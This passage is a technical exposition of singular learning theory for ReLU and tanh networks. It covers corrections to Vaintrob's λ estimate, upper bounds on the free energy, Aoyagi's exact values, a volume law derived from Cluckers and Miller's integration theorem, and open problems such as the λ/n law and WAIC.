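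Vaintrob expands f in Hermite polynomials, a set of orthogonal functions suited to Gaussian inputs, so K is half the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh units with weights between −1 and 1, the coefficients fall off so fast that with n data points only the first few, on the order of (log n)², are large enough to matter. The network then behaves as if it had about that many degrees of freedom. He predicts that the measured λ grows like (log n)², and his sampling experiment agrees. By his account, the true value is λ = 64, and the measured λ would reach it only at an astronomically large n.

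The value 64 is too high. Setting all the vᵢ to zero, or all the wᵢ, does give 128 conditions and hence an upper bound of 64, but there are cheaper ways to make f small. For small weights,

f(x) ≈ (Σ vᵢwᵢ)·x − ⅓(Σ vᵢwᵢ³)·x³ + ···

If every |wᵢ| is below t^(1/6), the cubic and later terms are of order √t or smaller, whatever the vᵢ are. The linear term is also that small with probability of order t^(1/3). The region where both conditions hold has volume of order t^(128/6 + 1/3), so λ is at most 21.7.

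The weights can be larger if more of the leading terms are required to cancel. With j cancellation conditions, the exponent is (128 + j² + j)/(4j + 2), which has a minimum of about 5.65 at j = 11. This matches the exact formula Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005 for tanh networks with one input. The true λ is therefore less than a tenth of Vaintrob's figure.

His main point still holds after the correction, but in a weaker form. The region that produces the exponent 5.65 has weights of size t^(1/46), which is still about 0.5 when t is 10⁻¹⁴. The limit is closer than he thought, but the network still approaches it very slowly. He regards measured values of λ as good measures of a network's effective complexity at a given data size, and objects only to explaining them by the geometry of a singularity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* similarly criticizes how researchers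 interpret their experiments.

If Vaintrob is right, the reply about smooth activations loses much of its purpose. Replacing ReLU with GELU allows a theorem about the large-data limit to apply, but a network trained on a realistic amount of data may be far from that limit.

The same point is clearer in the ReLU version of his example. Without biases, every unit with positive wᵢ computes a multiple of ReLU(x), and every unit with negative wᵢ a multiple of ReLU(−x). The whole network is therefore A·ReLU(x) + B·ReLU(−x), and K = ¼(A² + B²). If the wᵢ have both signs, A and B must both be small and the exponent is 1. If they all have the same sign, only one of the two must be small and the exponent is 1/2. The smaller exponent determines the behavior as n → ∞, so λ = 1/2. But under a symmetric prior the chance that all 128 signs agree is 2⁻¹²⁷, so the same-sign region outweighs the rest only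 when n reaches about 10⁷⁶. At any smaller n the network behaves as if λ were 1.

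## What has been proved without analyticity

For ReLU networks with bounded inputs and weights, one can prove the volume law and derive the leading term of the free energy directly, without replacing ReLU. The λ/n law, which gives the generalization error at each n, has not been proved this way.

### Devices from other non-analytic models

Non-analytic models came up in the theory before ReLU networks did. In *Equations of States*, Watanabe considers a mixture a·p₁(x) + (1 − a)·p₂(x) of two known densities. The log-likelihood ratio is not analytic at a = 0, because for negative a the mixture can be negative somewhere and have no logarithm. He fixes this by writing both weights as squares, a = α² and 1 − a = γ², so that the parameter (α, γ) lies on a circle and the mixture is a valid density on both sides of α = 0.

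Squaring is not enough when p₁/p₂ is unbounded, as it is for two normal densities with different means. If p₂ is the true density, the log-likelihood ratio is −log(1 + α²(p₁/p₂ − 1)), and its power series converges only for α² < 1/|p₁/p₂ − 1|. This interval becomes arbitrarily short as p₁/p₂ grows, so no single interval works for every data point.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, report that Watanabe's theorem can be extended to normal mixtures with a known common variance by bounding the log-likelihood ratio with analytic functions. They also tested the prediction on a mixture with three parameters, one weight and two means. For standard normal data the theory gives λ = 3/4, so twice the log ratio of the marginal likelihood to the likelihood under the true distribution should fall with slope 1.5 against log n, compared with 3 if λ were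 based on the parameter count. In simulations with 200 data sets at each of six sample sizes from 50 to 100, the slope was 1.62.

Neither method applies directly to ReLU. The corner of ReLU(x − b) is at b = x, which differs for every input, so no single change of parameter removes it. Analytic bounds work for the shift example, where K lies between two multiples of b². They fail for a unit that can die, because K is then zero on an open region of the parameter space. Any nonnegative analytic function that bounds a multiple of K from below must also be zero there, and therefore everywhere.

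### An upper bound for deep ReLU networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe avoid this difficulty by proving only an upper bound. They study regression with Gaussian noise in which the truth is itself a ReLU network, with N* layers of widths H*₁, H*₂ and so on, counting the input and output layers. The learner is at least as deep, and each of its hidden layers is at least as wide as the corresponding true layer. Any extra layers are at least as wide as the last true hidden layer. If the inputs are bounded or nonnegative, then

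E[Fₙ] ≤ nS + λ̄ log n + C, where λ̄ = ½ Σ H*ₖ(H*ₖ₋₁ + 1),

and the sum runs from k = 2 to N*. The sum counts the weights and biases of the true network, so the size of the learner does not affect λ̄. For other inputs, such as Gaussian ones, λ̄ is larger by ½H*₃(H₂ − H*₂), where H₂ is the width of the learner's first hidden layer.

The proof uses no derivatives. Subtracting the entropy term from the free energy leaves −log ∫ exp(−nKₙ(w))φ(w) dw, where Kₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio over the data. The logarithm of the integral is a convex function of Kₙ. By Jensen's inequality (the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average), replacing Kₙ by its mean K gives an upper bound:

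E[Fₙ] ≤ nS − log ∫ exp(−nK(w))φ(w) dw.

Restricting the integral to a smaller set of weights can only raise the right-hand side, so any set on which K is at most a constant divided by n gives an upper bound on the penalty. The exponential is at least a fixed positive number on that set, so the penalty is at most a constant minus the logarithm of the set's prior probability.

Nagayasu and Watanabe build this set by placing a copy of the true network inside the learner, with every copied weight and bias within 1/√n of its true value. The redundant units stay inactive, so their outgoing weights can take any value. In an extra layer, positive biases keep the copied units' inputs positive, where ReLU is the identity, so the layer applies only an invertible linear map and a shift. The output layer undoes both.

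ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Errors of size 1/√n in the copied weights therefore change the output by at most a constant times (‖x‖ + 1)/√n, and K is at most a constant times 1/n. Only the copied parameters have ranges that shrink with n. Each contributes a factor of 1/√n to the volume, and so ½ log n to the bound. With Gaussian inputs, some inputs activate the redundant units in the first hidden layer. The weights from those units to the copy must then also be within 1/√n of zero, which accounts for the extra term.

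Suppose the true network has widths 2, 3 and 1. It has 9 parameters going into the hidden layer and 4 going into the output, so λ̄ = 13/2 = 6.5 for bounded inputs. A learner with 10 hidden units has 41 parameters, so the regular formula would give 41/2 = 20.5. With Gaussian inputs, the seven redundant units raise λ̄ to 10. Extra layers don't change λ̄ in either case.

The redundant units do increase the constant C. With a uniform prior on weights between −1 and 1 and inputs in the square [−1, 1]², a unit is dead with probability 1/12. Seven dead units therefore add 7 log 12, or about 17, to the bound. In a learner with 1,000 hidden units, the redundant units would add about 2,500, far more than 6.5 log n at any realistic n.

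The coefficient can be lowered because each true hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function. For each unit, the neighbourhood used in the proof therefore has one direction along which it does not have to shrink as n grows. With this change, the same proof lowers the coefficient in the example from 6.5 to (13 − 3)/2 = 5.

A bound on the free energy limits the cumulative generalization error, but not the error at each n, because the expected errors at sample sizes 0 to n − 1 add up to E[Fₙ] − nS. For example, an error of 1 whenever n is a power of 2, and 0 otherwise, would add up to only about 1.44 log n. Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore assume that the error has an asymptotic expansion when they bound it by λ̄/n.

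Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, bound the error at each n, but for posteriors tempered with a power β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior average of the squared error is at most

(A/n)·(λ̄ log n + log(2/δ) + C),

where A depends on β, the noise and the size of the outputs. The order is (log n)/n instead of 1/n, and the constants are large. If the outputs stay between −1 and 1 and the noise has variance 1, the theorem covers only β below 1/9, and A is at least 144. The squared error can never exceed 4 in that case. With λ̄ = 6.5, the leading term of the bound drops below 4 only at about n = 1,750.

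### Exact values for one hidden layer

Aoyagi gives exact values of λ for networks with one hidden layer. She assumes Gaussian noise and a smooth prior that is positive at the true parameter, and she removes any unit that is inactive for every input near that parameter. She then divides the input space according to which hidden units are active. On each piece the network is linear in the input, with coefficients that are polynomials in the weights, so algebraic geometry applies. The resulting λ is a sum of the known λ values of linear networks, one for each group of hidden units.

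Suppose the three hidden units in the network with widths 2, 3 and 1 have their corners on three different lines that cross the input region. Each unit is then its own group, equivalent to a linear network with three inputs (counting the bias), one hidden unit and one output, which has λ = 3/2. The three groups contribute 9/2 and the output constant, which her model leaves out, adds 1/2, so the total is 5, which agrees with the improved upper bound. The same sum for the five-unit network in the 2020 experiment gives 8, the value obtained earlier by counting directions of curvature.

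The method treats the pieces of the input space as fixed, although their boundaries move with the weights. This is harmless when the corners are distinct, because moving a corner by a small distance h changes the function by order h on a strip of width h, which adds only a term of order h³ to K.

It does matter when several units share a corner. In the three-unit spike from earlier at δ = 0, the corners coincide and the outgoing weights q, −2q and q cancel. With the three units as one group, the formula gives λ = 1, because the slope and the intercept to the right of the corner must both vanish. But nearby weights can also separate the corners and form a triangle of width δ, with K proportional to δ³. The separation must therefore also be below about t^(1/3), so the volume exponent near this parameter is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. This calculation is elementary and does not come from a published paper.

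Aoyagi takes the free-energy expansion from Watanabe's theorem, so her result is about the exponent λ and does not prove the expansion for ReLU networks.

### The volume law for ReLU networks

A more general approach treats the network as a semialgebraic function, meaning one whose graph can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. ReLU is semialgebraic, and so is a whole ReLU network as a function of its inputs and weights together.

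Suppose the inputs are uniform on a box and the prior is uniform on a cube. For fixed weights, the kinks of the two networks cut the box into finitely many polytopes, and on each the difference Δ between the outputs is linear in x. The integral of Δ² over a polytope is a polynomial in the coefficients of Δ and the coordinates of the vertices. Since these coordinates are ratios of polynomials in the weights, K is semialgebraic too.

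The volume law concerns V(t), the prior probability that K(w) < t, which is also an integral. Integrals of semialgebraic functions need not be semialgebraic. In an example from *Math for AI safety*, K = a²b² on the square [−1, 1]² gives V(t) = √t·(1 + ½ log(1/t)), which is not semialgebraic because of the logarithm.

Cluckers and Miller (2009), in *Stability under integration of sums of products of real globally subanalytic functions*, study integrals of subanalytic functions, a larger class built from polynomials and from analytic functions restricted to bounded boxes. They call a function constructible if it is a finite sum of products of subanalytic functions and logarithms of positive subanalytic functions. They prove that integrating a constructible function over some of its variables gives a constructible function of the others, so logarithms are the only new functions needed to express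 integrals of subanalytic functions. By their account, Lion and Rolin had proved a weaker statement for bounded functions, and Comte, Lion and Rolin had then proved the case that matters here, that the volumes of a subanalytic family of sets are constructible.

The sets K(w) < t form such a family, so V(t) is constructible. Near t = 0, a subanalytic function of one variable is a power of t times a convergent series in some fractional power of t. V(t) is therefore a finite sum of such functions multiplied by whole powers of log t, and its largest term has the form

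constant × t^λ × (log 1/t)^(m−1), with λ rational.

This is the volume law, except that λ can be 0, unlike in the analytic case. It is 0 for the dead unit. Cluckers and Miller do not discuss learning theory, so the result for ReLU networks is a deduction from their theorem.

The same argument works for any input density that is analytic on the closed box, such as a Gaussian cut off at the edges. It does not extend to the full Gaussian, because the dead unit's K, roughly exp(−b²/(2w²)), is not subanalytic at w = 0. Some wider frameworks of well-behaved functions, called o-minimal structures, include the exponential function, but Cluckers and Miller describe integrals in o-minimal settings as "very little understood".

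### From volume to free energy

The volume law determines the integral of exp(−nK). Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, show this by elementary probability for the case where K is already a product of powers of the coordinates. With w drawn from the prior, −log K(w) is then a sum of independent exponential variables, one for each coordinate that appears in K. The smallest of their rates is λ, and m is the number of variables that share it. A ReLU network need not have such a product form, but V(t) is enough, because

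∫ exp(−nK(w))φ(w) dw = n ∫ exp(−nt)V(t) dt.

By the volume law, this is a constant times n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) to leading order.

The remaining problem is the randomness of the data, which is easy to control for a tempered posterior with β < 1. The following argument is elementary and does not come from a published paper. Let Z(β) be the integral of exp(−βnKₙ(w))φ(w). Jensen's inequality gives the same upper bound as before, with n replaced by βn. Since −log is a convex function, it also gives a lower bound:

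E[−log Z(β)] ≥ −log E[Z(β)].

To compute E[Z(β)], fix the weights and an input. Averaging over the Gaussian noise gives

E[exp(−βf)] = exp(−½β(1 − β)Δ²).

If the outputs are bounded, averaging over the inputs and multiplying over n data points gives at most exp(−cnK), for some c > 0 that depends on β. Both bounds then equal λ log n − (m − 1) log log n up to a constant. The tempered free energy therefore has the form given by Watanabe's theorem, and the derivation doesn't divide by √K. Wang and Yang use a similar inequality for more general noise, but they use it to bound the error rather than to find the free energy.

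For ordinary Bayes, β = 1, the average over the noise is 1 for all weights, so this lower bound is zero. Splitting the weights at K = M(log n)/n, for a large constant M, gives a better one:

- **Below the threshold:** the expected contribution to Z(1) is exactly V(M(log n)/n), because the likelihood ratio has mean 1 at every w. This is n^(−λ) up to powers of log n.
- **Above the threshold:** the bound for β = ½ shows that, at any single w, the likelihood ratio rarely exceeds n^(−λ−1). The probability is at most a power of 1/n, which can be made as high as needed by increasing M. The output changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights, so checking a grid of about n^d points covers every w. The total contribution is then negligible with high probability.

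Together with the upper bound, this gives

E[Fₙ] = nS + λ log n + a term of order log log n

for a ReLU network with bounded weights and inputs as above. The narrow triangles therefore do not change the coefficient.

The tempered bounds also justify Watanabe's criterion WBIC to leading order. WBIC estimates the free energy by averaging the total loss over a tempered posterior with β = 1/log n. Apart from the entropy term, this average is the derivative of −log Z(β). As β goes to zero, c/β tends to 1, so the upper and lower bounds on the mean of −log Z(β) approach each other. Both behave like λ log(βn), apart from a log log term that is almost constant over a small range of β. Since −log Z(β) is concave in β, its average slope is close to λ/β, which is λ log n.

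### What remains unproved

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no proof of Watanabe's full set of theorems for ReLU networks, or for piecewise analytic or o-minimal models in general. The searches did not specifically target AI-written manuscripts, so they could have missed a proof in one.

The most important missing result is the λ/n law. The free-energy formula implies that the cumulative generalization error is λ log n to leading order, so if n times the expected error at n has a limit, that limit must be λ. But the error at n is the difference between two consecutive free energies, minus S. This error would be about λ/n, much smaller than the log log n uncertainty in each free energy, so the limit's existence does not follow from the formula.

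The criterion WAIC has the same problem. It estimates the generalization loss by adding a correction to the training loss. For β = 1, the correction is twice the gap between the average training loss of single posterior draws and the training loss of the averaged prediction. Watanabe proves that the expected value of WAIC matches the expected generalization loss up to an error smaller than 1/n. His proof requires the noise term ξₙ to converge, and it does not converge in a ReLU network that can form narrow triangles.
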